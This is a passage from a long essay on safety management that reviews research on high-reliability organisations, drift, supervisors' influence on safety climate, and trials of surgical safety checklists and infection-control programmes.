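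La Porte and Consolini reply that carrier crews use central control and local discretion at different times. Perrow could answer that the dangerous case is an unfamiliar emergency, in which a crew needs both at once. Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides for classifying systems loosely. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some industries were from their accident records, which would make his argument circular. But air traffic control does not refute him, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Here, too, operators' judgement could work because of decisions made far from the control room.

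The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned the safety records. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the US command that controlled nuclear weapons, which had money, discipline and several layers of checks, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan found a long list of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit set off the take-off signal instead of the intruder alarm, and pilots started out in nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

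Sagan also doubted that such organisations learn much from near misses, because people have reasons to hide errors and commanders have reasons to describe a narrow escape as proof that the system works. The carrier study gives this some support, since crews did not have to report a wrong brake setting if someone corrected it in time, and so nobody knows how many there were. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or robust defences. The Wisconsin case fits both readings, since one man's improvisation ended a danger that the safeguard had caused.

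The choice of sites is a more basic weakness. Bourrier writes that the Berkeley group decided in advance which organisations were highly reliable and never meant to sample the rest. Roberts concedes that most later research has done the same. Part of the group's purpose was to challenge the claim that all such organisations soon fail spectacularly, and studying only successes is enough for that. But it cannot show why these organisations succeeded, because less safe ones may also defer to expertise and train constantly. A good record in one part of a company also may not extend to the others. Roberts lists the 2010 explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among later failures of reliability.

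The carriers' history raises the same difficulty. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. In between, it introduced angled decks, better landing aids and more reliable aircraft, and its aircraft fleet shrank. The researchers arrived in the 1980s and, according to Roberts, knew little about how the organisations had reached their level of safety. Leveson and colleagues add that carriers in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather with little loss, and that their technology changes slowly. Neither condition holds in most competitive industries, which is a problem for anyone who wants to run AI laboratories like nuclear plants.

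### Drift

Drift is the gradual, locally sensible movement of practice away from the written rule. Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organisational researcher, described a fatal example in *Friendly Fire* (2000). After the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft patrolled a zone in northern Iraq that was closed to Iraqi aircraft. The written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other friendly aircraft entered. Army helicopters often entered before the sweep because they had to travel when their passengers needed to. Inside the zone, they kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside it. The crews of the radar planes that controlled the airspace got used to paying the helicopters little attention.

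Nothing went wrong for almost three years. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters entered the no-fly zone for the first sweep of the day and found two helicopters ahead of them. The pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be there, and the helicopters did not give the right electronic reply. The pilots flew past to look, mistook the American Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people. The radar crew did not intervene. Snook argues that each group followed its own local practice while assuming that the others still followed the written rules. A departure from the rules that is harmless within one unit can therefore become lethal when another unit relies on them.

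Drift can also change the standard itself. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept damage to the rubber seals, or O-rings, in the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1981, engineers first found that hot gas had eroded a seal. They analysed the damage, judged that it left enough margin, recorded their reasoning and approved further flights. Each safe return made similar damage look more normal, a process Vaughan named "normalization of deviance". A backup seal added to the confidence, but Leveson and colleagues note that the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

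Vaughan concluded that the managers and engineers had largely conformed to NASA's own rules. An inspector would have found few violations, because the definition of acceptable risk had changed along with the practice. On the evening before the launch of Challenger in January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. All seven crew members died. A sailor on a carrier deck could have stopped a landing on a suspicion, but these engineers could only advise, and their superiors wanted proof that a launch would be unsafe.

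Executives can make an organisation more likely to drift towards disaster by removing the people who would notice the drift. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities for several years and concluded that organisations can drift in this way unless they keep the resources to learn from unusual events. Busby and Iszatt-White argue that disorder can also hide dangerous discrepancies, which is a reason to keep written rules up to date even where skilled people often adapt them.

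The software engineers in California could see the skewed forecasts and adjusted the program to account for them. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots over Iraq had no way to observe each other's habits, and only a commander with authority over both groups could have compared them.

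## Supervisors and what safety climate surveys measure

Few operators meet the executives who approve their company's safety rules. They learn how seriously to take a rule from the supervisor who assigns their work and reacts when it runs late. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion, has spent much of his career measuring supervisors' influence. He and Gil Luria compared climate surveys with engineering audits in 36 factories, and he has also run experiments that changed how supervisors talk to their workers.

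### How researchers measure climate

In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) gave factory workers two lists of 16 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The list about top management included "Considers safety when setting production speed and schedules". The list about the worker's direct supervisor included "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule".

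Several survey statements concern conflicts between safety and the company's other goals, because workers learn the real priority from those conflicts. If a supervisor regularly tells a team to skip a check when production is behind, the team learns that the check is optional, even if the manual requires it.

Researchers then average the answers. Zohar and Luria, for example, averaged workers' ratings of their supervisors within each work group to get its "group climate", and their ratings of top management across each plant to get its "organisation climate", or plant climate for short.

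An average of 3 means little if half the group answered 1 and the other half 5. Researchers therefore compare the spread of answers within a group with the spread that random answers would produce. On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance (a measure of spread) of 2. If a group's answers to a question have a variance of 0.5, its agreement score is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The formula for a whole questionnaire tends to give higher scores, and Zohar and Luria acknowledge that it can overstate agreement. Their median scores were 0.80 for groups and 0.84 for plants.

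Workers in the same group still differed a good deal in what they thought of their supervisors, and group membership accounted for only about 17% of the variation in individual views. Averaging a group's responses brings out what those views have in common, but members agree only to a degree.

Questionnaires also vary in quality. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, collected 1,504 questions from 62 earlier instruments and discarded 570 because they did not fit the definition of safety climate. Some of the rejected questions asked whether the job was hazardous. A roofer can have a dangerous job and a careful boss, so combining questions about hazards with questions about supervision distorts the score.

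### Thirty-six plants

Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants that made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. About 88% of those approached took part. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments and used a checklist, covering items such as machine handling and protective equipment, to record how much of the behaviour they saw was safe. The average was 66% safe. A senior inspector separately scored each plant on 14 engineering matters, including noise, fire and toxic hazards.

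Plant climate correlated .46 with the engineering audits, and group climate correlated .38 with safe behaviour. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.) The correlations between plant climate and behaviour and between group climate and the audits were weaker, at .20 each.

This pattern fits how companies divide authority. A shop-floor supervisor usually cannot buy a ventilation system, but can tell someone to put on a mask. Executives therefore seem to have the most direct influence on engineered controls, and supervisors on procedural ones. The estimates are rough, however. With only 36 plants, a correlation of .46 is compatible with a true value from about .15 to nearly .70.

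Zohar and Luria then used a three-step mediation test to check whether top management influenced workers' behaviour directly or only through supervisors. Each step allowed for how hazardous the plant's processes were.

1. They checked whether plant climate predicted behaviour. It did, though it accounted for only about 5% of the differences between groups.
2. They checked whether plant climate predicted group climate. It did, accounting for about 16%.
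3. They put both climates into one equation, which in effect compares groups that rate their supervisors equally but work in plants where top management has different ratings. If top management reached workers by some other route, the groups in the better plants should still behave more safely. Zohar and Luria could not detect any such difference. Group climate still predicted behaviour strongly, and the full equation explained 19%.

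The published correlations lead to much the same answer. Plant climate correlated with group climate at .41, and group climate correlated with behaviour at .38. If plant climate affected behaviour only through group climate, its correlation with behaviour should be about .41 × .38, or .16. The actual figure was .20, so any direct effect would be small.

The test suggests that executives influence conduct through supervisors, who may be passing on messages that came from above. Part of group climate's advantage comes from the comparison itself. Every group in a plant has the same plant score, so that score cannot explain differences in behaviour between those groups. Both climate ratings also came from a single survey. A careful group might rate its supervisor well because its members are careful, although observers recorded behaviour independently, after the workers had filled in the questionnaire.

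Supervisors do more than relay what they hear from above. Zohar and Luria found that, among groups whose climate differed from their plant's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% had a higher climate than the plant. They suggest that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than company policy more readily than one who is laxer, as long as the strictness does not cost too much. The figure is puzzling because workers on average rated top management higher than supervisors (3.69 against 3.37), so one would expect more groups below their plant than above it. Rescaling the scores might account for this, but Zohar and Luria do not explain how they made the comparison.

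Zohar and Luria's later study, *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers* (2010), gives better support for the idea that supervisors can protect a group from a careless company. They found that where workers thought the company cared little about safety, some supervisors still maintained a higher safety climate in their own groups. These were "transformational" leaders, a term psychologists use for those who inspire people and take an interest in them individually.

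Companies can limit supervisors' discretion. In the 36 plants, group climate followed plant climate more closely where work was routine and governed by detailed procedures. But these conditions added only about three percentage points to the variation explained, and much of the work that matters most in an emergency is not routine.

### Changing only what supervisors do

Surveys alone cannot show that a change in supervisors' behavior would change workers' behavior, so Zohar and his colleagues tried to change how supervisors behaved. They reasoned that working safely has an immediate drawback, such as a slower pace or an uncomfortable mask, while the reward is usually just that no accident happens. A supervisor can supply a more immediate reward, or a reprimand, several times a day.

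*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports an experiment with 36 groups in a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their most recent conversation with their supervisor. In 18 groups, the supervisor received a weekly report showing how often those conversations had touched on safety. In these groups, the share that did rose from 9% to 58%, minor injuries fell, and earplug use and climate scores improved. In the 18 comparison groups, that share did not change. The supervisors' own bosses also received the figures and used them to press for safety, so the result reflects the combined effect of two layers of management.

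Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, came closer to isolating the supervisor's effect. They studied a company that built sections of large metal structures, where 26 supervisors all reported to the same manufacturing manager. They randomly assigned 13 to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. Students telephoned seven to nine workers in every team and asked how much their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. A graduate student showed the supervisor a bar chart of the team's answers, and the supervisor chose a target for each bar. These graduate students had about an hour's training and gave no advice on which targets to choose.

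| Measure | Feedback group: before | After | No feedback: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stressed safety (1–3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Supervisor stressed speed (1–3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workers' own account of their safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
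| Outside auditors' score (1–10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The first two rows come from telephone interviews before and after the first feedback session. The other rows compare measurements taken about seven months apart. The auditors' score is the most persuasive because the two auditors did not know which teams had received feedback. All 26 teams had the same executives, rules and equipment budget, so these cannot explain why only one set of teams improved.

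The trial was small, with thirteen teams in each group. One supervisor refused to take part, so the researchers moved his team to the comparison group and replaced it with another. Workers in the comparison group also reported safer behaviour afterwards, perhaps because the telephone calls had made them think about safety. The results table appears to contain an error, since it gives average scores for teamwork messages of 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale that starts at 1. Zohar and Polachek had planned a follow-up a year later but cancelled it when the company changed hands. They also did not report what happened to output, which a manager would want to know because supervisors talked less about speed.

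The researchers limited the audit to hazards that the teams could control, leaving out those that depended on senior management. The trial therefore shows that supervisors can improve conduct and housekeeping, but not whether they could get a company to replace a corroded pipe. Senior managers had also endorsed the project at an opening meeting for all the supervisors, and nobody knows whether the same feedback would work in a company whose managers resented it.

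An earlier set of projects suggests that support from higher management affects how far the change goes. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes projects at an oil refinery, a bakery-products plant and a dairy in which supervisors received fortnightly feedback. Section managers discussed the figures with each supervisor, and senior managers received summaries that showed supervisors' conversations alongside workers' conduct and output. In the refining section, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from about 35% to 70%, and the unsafe acts on the checklist, such as using tools that could give off sparks, fell from about 20% of observations to almost none.

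The dairy improved less. Its managers put less pressure on supervisors, who had little or no safety training, and asked them to work on product quality at the same time. By the end, about 30% of the observed behaviour was still unsafe. The most persistent unsafe habit was wedging doors open, because forklift drivers who kept them shut had to stop twice at every doorway. None of the three projects had a comparison group, so other changes at these companies could have contributed to the results. For example, a multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently bought a majority stake in the bakery.

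These experiments provide good evidence that working through supervisors is a practical way to change behaviour. They provide less evidence about where the motive for the change comes from. Somebody above the supervisors had to let the researchers in and, in the 2002 and 2003 projects, keep asking about the results. An executive who wants procedural controls to work could start by finding out what supervisors talk about when production is behind schedule. That may be harder where people work far apart. According to *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs*, supervisors who can easily see their workers may have more incentive to talk to them about safety.

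Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, point out that earlier experiments had focused on how supervisors deal with employees. Their field experiment in health care combined activities at several levels of the organisation. Safety climate and behaviour both improved, but the combination makes it difficult to tell which level was responsible.

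### Reactor shutdowns and staff injuries

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the best test of whether survey scores are informative about more dangerous technology. Two of the three researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 sites, or 97% of US nuclear plants, and received 2,876 usable replies. The response rate was 48%, well below the rates in Zohar's factories.

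Plants with higher overall scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −.37) and in 2011 (−.27). They also had fewer staff errors in 2010, and fewer of their workers took concerns to the regulator in 2011. Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the plants' records, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The correlations were modest, though, since a correlation of −.37 means that the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in shutdowns between plants.

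The survey had separate questions on management's commitment to safety and on supervisors, so its results can be roughly compared with Zohar and Luria's. These are the correlations for 2010. A negative figure means that better scores went with fewer problems.

| Plant record in 2010 | Management commitment | Supervisor responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.34 | −.26 |
| Inspection findings pointing to wider weaknesses | −.44 | −.28 |
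| Errors by staff | −.38 | −.40 |
| Staff injuries | −.01 | .01 |

Ratings of supervisors are no more closely related to the outcomes here than ratings of management are, except slightly for staff errors, the outcome closest to the conduct that Zohar and Luria's observers recorded. These differences are weak evidence because the two ratings were highly correlated (.81) and because averaging across a whole plant hides the variation between its work groups, which is where a supervisor's influence would show.

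The injury row supports the criticism of BP for judging its refineries by injury rates. Survey scores that correlated with shutdowns and inspection findings had no relationship with injuries in 2010. Their correlation with injuries in 2011 was −.25, which just missed statistical significance.

### Which comes first, and what the surveys miss

The link between climate and safety is well established across many industries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis comparing personal and organisational factors, found that group climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples covering more than 186,000 workers. It found that a supportive environment had the most consistent effect among the factors that help people work safely, and that hazards had the most consistent effect among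 the demands that make it harder.

Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses from 2006 to 2010. Correlations between safety culture and accidents or injuries ranged from −.22 to −.39, so culture accounts for roughly 5% to 15% of the differences in accident rates. Correlations with workers' own reports of safe behaviour were stronger, from .43 to .61. Some of that gap probably arises because the same person answers both sets of questions, and someone who is content at work may rate both the boss and their own conduct generously. Zohar and Luria's correlation of .38, which relied on observers instead of self-reports, is probably a fairer guide.

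Part of the link between safety climate and accidents probably exists because accidents affect the climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, separated studies by whether they measured climate or injuries first, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. A company's poor score may therefore reflect its past accidents as much as it predicts future ones.

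Studies that follow the same people over time have mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a study by Neal and Griffin (2006) that tracked groups for five years. Climate predicted workers' motivation, motivation predicted safe behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but climate did not predict those accidents by itself. Heritage (2012), in *Lagged Relationships between a Multilevel Model of Safety Climate and Employee Safety*, surveyed an Australian oil and gas company in two successive years. Workers' ratings of supervisors and managers in the first year predicted how many near misses they reported in the second. Near-miss reports are hard to interpret, however, because workers who trust their supervisor may be more willing to make them.

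Company records don't rely on workers to rate their own conduct, and Beus and colleagues (2017) found the expected links between their survey and incidents that organisations had recorded both before and after it. But a company may have reasons to undercount incidents, especially if managers' bonuses depend on the injury rate. Zohar and Polachek's trial provides the best evidence on the direction of cause, because feedback was randomly assigned and supervisors' conduct changed first. It supports a causal link from supervisors' conduct to climate and to conditions on the shop floor. There is no comparable evidence that raising a whole company's score prevents major accidents.

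A more basic objection is that most of this research concerns gloves, earplugs, guard rails and slippery floors. A supervisor can easily see that someone has no gloves on, but not that a control-room operator has misunderstood a rising pressure reading. Climate surveys mostly measure whether people feel that their superiors want them to put safety first, which affects whether an operator is willing to stop the line. They are less informative about whether the operator will notice that the line needs stopping. The Deepwater Horizon crew probably failed to notice the danger, rather than being unwilling to stop work.

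Defenders can reply that the same schedule pressures apply to large and small hazards, and the nuclear results give them some support. Two parts of that survey correlated significantly with the plants' records most often. One was a "questioning attitude", which includes promptly identifying and reporting conditions that could affect nuclear safety. The other was decision-making that errs on the side of caution. Both are close to what an operator needs when an alarm is ambiguous.

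Much less is known about how to improve them. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026), in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, searched research from 2001 to 2025 for the US Federal Aviation Administration and sorted the results under ten traits of a good safety culture. They found programmes that trained leaders, encouraged people to raise concerns and improved the planning of work, but none for questioning attitude or decision-making.

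## Trials of safety controls that were ordered and controls that were adopted

Some hospitals have adopted a safety control because a government pressed them to, and others because their own staff wanted it. Hospitals also record enough deaths and infections to show whether the control made a difference in each group, a comparison that refineries and reactors seldom allow.

Researchers have studied the surgical safety checklist, a procedural control, most closely. Its 19 items come from World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Members confirm aloud who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss what could go wrong.

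### The eight-hospital pilot

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight cities, including Toronto, Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed 3,955 more patients in the same operating rooms. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

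The paper gives no confidence intervals, which show the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. A rough calculation from its figures gives 95% intervals of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points for the fall in the death rate and 2.7 to 5.3 points for the fall in the complication rate.

Hospital administrators and frontline staff both supported the pilot. The researchers required each hospital to have a local investigator in charge and the backing of its administration, and staff adjusted the checklist to fit their own routines.

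The reason patients did better is less clear. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital in a high-income country, staff were already doing all six for 94% of patients, and complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, although nobody could measure how faithfully teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Without a comparison group, the researchers could not separate these explanations from other changes at the hospitals.

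In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain. The pilot therefore did not show that deaths would halve in such hospitals.

### Ontario

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined 101 hospitals that adopted a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, more than a third of them in April 2010. It compared two three-month periods at each hospital, one ending three months before adoption and the other beginning three months after. The periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations, respectively.

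| Outcome | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complication within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that patients did better afterwards. Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a fall of about a fifth in deaths, which would be a large benefit for a two-minute conversation. The data rule out a benefit close to what earlier studies had suggested. A pooled analysis of three of those studies found a relative risk of death of 0.57, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.76.

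Critics blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop it, replied in *When checklists work and when they don’t*, a guest post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. He suspected that a government mandate achieves little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work. He also compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

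It is reasonable to suspect that records sometimes show a control was used when nobody applied it properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% after that. A designated coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether each operation counted as compliant. Bryce Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief who had helped lead the pilot's Toronto site, and three co-authors objected in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited these reports. Even at the hospital where Urbach worked, they wrote, colleagues had to remind some surgeons repeatedly to take the checklist seriously.

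Evidence from elsewhere makes Ontario's reports of near-perfect checklist use hard to believe. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. If Ontario's teams were similar, their reports satisfied the ministry while surgery went on much as before, which is an example of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. But Urbach and colleagues worked from hospital records and did not observe any operations.

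The critics also thought the follow-up was too short. Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports Gawande's view that three months was too soon to judge the checklist, and that the operations may have been too few and too simple. Taylor and his co-authors pointed out that US veterans' hospitals prepared for at least a year before training teams to use a checklist, and that deaths there later fell by 18%. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late.

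The objection about simple cases is partly valid. About 61% of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, and deaths after such operations are rare with or without a checklist. But deaths also fell among patients who stayed in hospital, from 1.71% to 1.58%, and among emergency patients, from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and both were proportionally similar to the overall fall.

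Taylor and his co-authors overreached when they concluded from the P value of 0.07, with 93% confidence, that 70 people had died for lack of the checklist. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect. It does not give the probability that the checklist saved anyone.

Urbach and colleagues replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that few critics had considered that the checklist itself might be much less effective than the early studies suggested. North American hospitals had long required several of its items, including marking the surgical site. The claimed benefit also exceeded both the combined benefit of the checklist's parts and the share of surgical deaths that earlier researchers considered preventable.

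They also argued that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist will overstate its benefit. This bias probably affects the Dutch figures. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for those whose teams did not use it at all, and it is hard to see how leaving out a new checklist could be that harmful. But the eight-hospital pilot enrolled patients consecutively, whether or not their teams completed the checklist, so this bias cannot explain its results.

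Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician prominent in patient safety, argued in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study that teams had probably not used the checklist. He told PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and had at first thought something must be wrong with the study. His explanation may be right, but without direct measurements of use, people could explain away any disappointing result in this way, just as they could blame any failed order on a "weak mandate". Whether or not he is right, Ontario's policy of public reporting did not quickly produce the large fall in deaths that its supporters expected. The checklist also came with more than an order, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or training when they introduced it.

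### South Carolina

By March 2011 all 65 hospitals that performed surgery in South Carolina had agreed to introduce a checklist, and the state's hospital association ran a voluntary programme to help them. According to a summary in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, each hospital formed a team that included both clinicians and executives, surveyed staff about safety, tried out the checklist and adapted it to local needs. Trainers then taught surgical teams to use it, and observers watched operations and gave feedback.

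*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), by Haynes and colleagues, compares the 14 hospitals that completed the programme by December 2013 with 44 others in the state. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the hospitals that completed it and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others, though chance could explain the rise. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other to remove any trend the two share, and estimated the gap at 22%. The published P value of 0.0021 implies a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 33%.

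That interval overlaps with Ontario's. A true fall in deaths of 10% to 20% would fit both studies, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. However, Ontario's figures include day surgery and South Carolina's do not.

The hospitals that finished had also selected themselves. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began, which makes it less likely that the better hospitals simply volunteered. But a hospital that completes a twelve-part programme may have a new chief surgeon, spare money or staff already determined to improve, and any of these could reduce deaths without a checklist. Drug trials show how large such differences can be. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial reported in 1980, about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, against 28% of those who took fewer. Since the pills were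 placebos, the gap must have come from differences between the men.

*Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) covers 207 operations that hospital staff observed at ten South Carolina hospitals. Surgical teams completed all 12 recorded items in only 13% of operations, and at least 80% of the items in 47%. Teams completed more of the checklist when the surgeon visibly supported it and when team members worked well together. In a separate survey, 55% of physicians and 58% of other staff reported that their whole team always stopped at all three points. These hospitals had volunteered for the programme and then for the research, so Ontario's reported figures of 98% or more look even less plausible as a measure of full use.

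Singer and colleagues also asked the people leading the work at 32 hospitals in North and South Carolina how they had done it. Senior managers' engagement distinguished the hospitals reporting the most improvement from the rest more clearly than any other factor, but it was also the part of the programme that hospitals achieved least. Only 24% of the teams could easily find time for staff to work on improvement projects, a staffing problem that surgeons and nurses can rarely solve. These results are suggestive at best, because the same people rated both their managers and their own success.

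Adopting a safety control voluntarily does not guarantee better results. A group of Michigan hospitals joined Keystone Surgery, a programme that combined a checklist with work on safety culture. An evaluation by Reames and colleagues, summarised in PSNet's *A checklist-based intervention to improve surgical outcomes in Michigan* (2015), found no difference in infections or deaths between these hospitals and others. Many of the participating hospitals lacked the means to collect results and report them regularly to staff.

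Scotland, by contrast, introduced the checklist through a national safety programme with local clinical champions and continuing monitoring. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. The programme included other measures, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the checklist.

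Urbach and colleagues had criticised the lack of a randomised trial of the checklist. Haugen and colleagues reported one in 2015, from two Norwegian hospitals where surgical specialties switched to the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The trial strengthens the case that the checklist can work when researchers and local staff introduce it carefully, but a trial in two hospitals cannot show what happens when a government asks a hundred hospitals to introduce it.

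### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care staff often place a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), by Peter Pronovost and colleagues, describes a project in more than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The project promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and wearing full protective clothing, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

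The project also gave staff the authority to stop doctors. Staff used a checklist during each insertion and were told to halt any doctor who missed a step, except in emergencies. Executives could get supplies that nurses could not. Gawande wrote in *The Checklist*, a 2007 article in the *New Yorker*, that fewer than a third of the units had chlorhexidine soap when the project began, and that the executives assigned to them had it supplied within weeks.

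The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per thousand days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, but the researchers had no comparison group of units outside the project. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* compared this result with Ontario's disappointing one.

England then tried to repeat the success with a national programme called Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in *'Matching Michigan'* (2013) that 215 intensive care units took part. Groups of units joined at different times so that the organisers could check whether infections fell faster after training. In adult units the infection rate fell over 20 months from 3.7 to 1.48 per thousand catheter days, almost exactly the level Michigan had reached. But the decline did not speed up after training. Infections acquired before intensive care fell in parallel, though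 the programme did not target them. The improvement was therefore probably part of a trend already under way.

A before-and-after study of the English units would have attributed a 60% reduction to the programme. Michigan's result comes from the same kind of comparison, so part of the fall there may also have come from a wider trend. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that these infections fell by 58% in American intensive care units between 2001 and 2009, although the Michigan project and the projects that copied it contributed to that decline. Michigan also started from a much higher average rate, so it had more room to improve.

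Mary Dixon-Woods, a British social scientist, led research into both programmes. *Explaining Michigan* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, offered a theory, developed afterwards, of why the American project had worked, and it credited other factors besides the checklist. Hospitals felt pressure to join once others had, and clinicians formed a network whose members cared what the others thought. Many doctors had accepted infections as unavoidable, but the project presented them as a problem that professionals could solve, and each unit saw its own infection figures. The organisers also put pressure on units that fell behind, much as the nuclear industry's institute uses chief executives' opinions of one another.

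For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 19 English intensive care units, 17 of which were in the Matching Michigan programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Of those 17, one transformed its practice, five stepped up work they were already doing and 11 changed little. Earlier national campaigns had tackled infections, so many staff saw little need for another. Some also associated the programme with infection policies they saw as punitive and imposed from above. Units did better where local leaders could build agreement among colleagues and where staff had reliable figures on their unit's infections.

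These interviews explain why the English programme may have added little, but they cannot prove that resentment of orders was the cause. The earlier campaigns had also come from above, and if they helped start the downward trend, orders may have produced much of the improvement before the volunteers arrived. The figures are also uncertain, since Dixon-Woods and colleagues reported in *What Counts?* (2012) that English units collected and classified infection data in different ways.

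### When senior managers walk the wards

Many hospitals ask executives to visit wards and talk to staff, partly to show that they care about safety. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer tested this practice in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015). They randomly selected 19 hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed work in 56 areas, asked staff what needed improving and worked with them to fix it.

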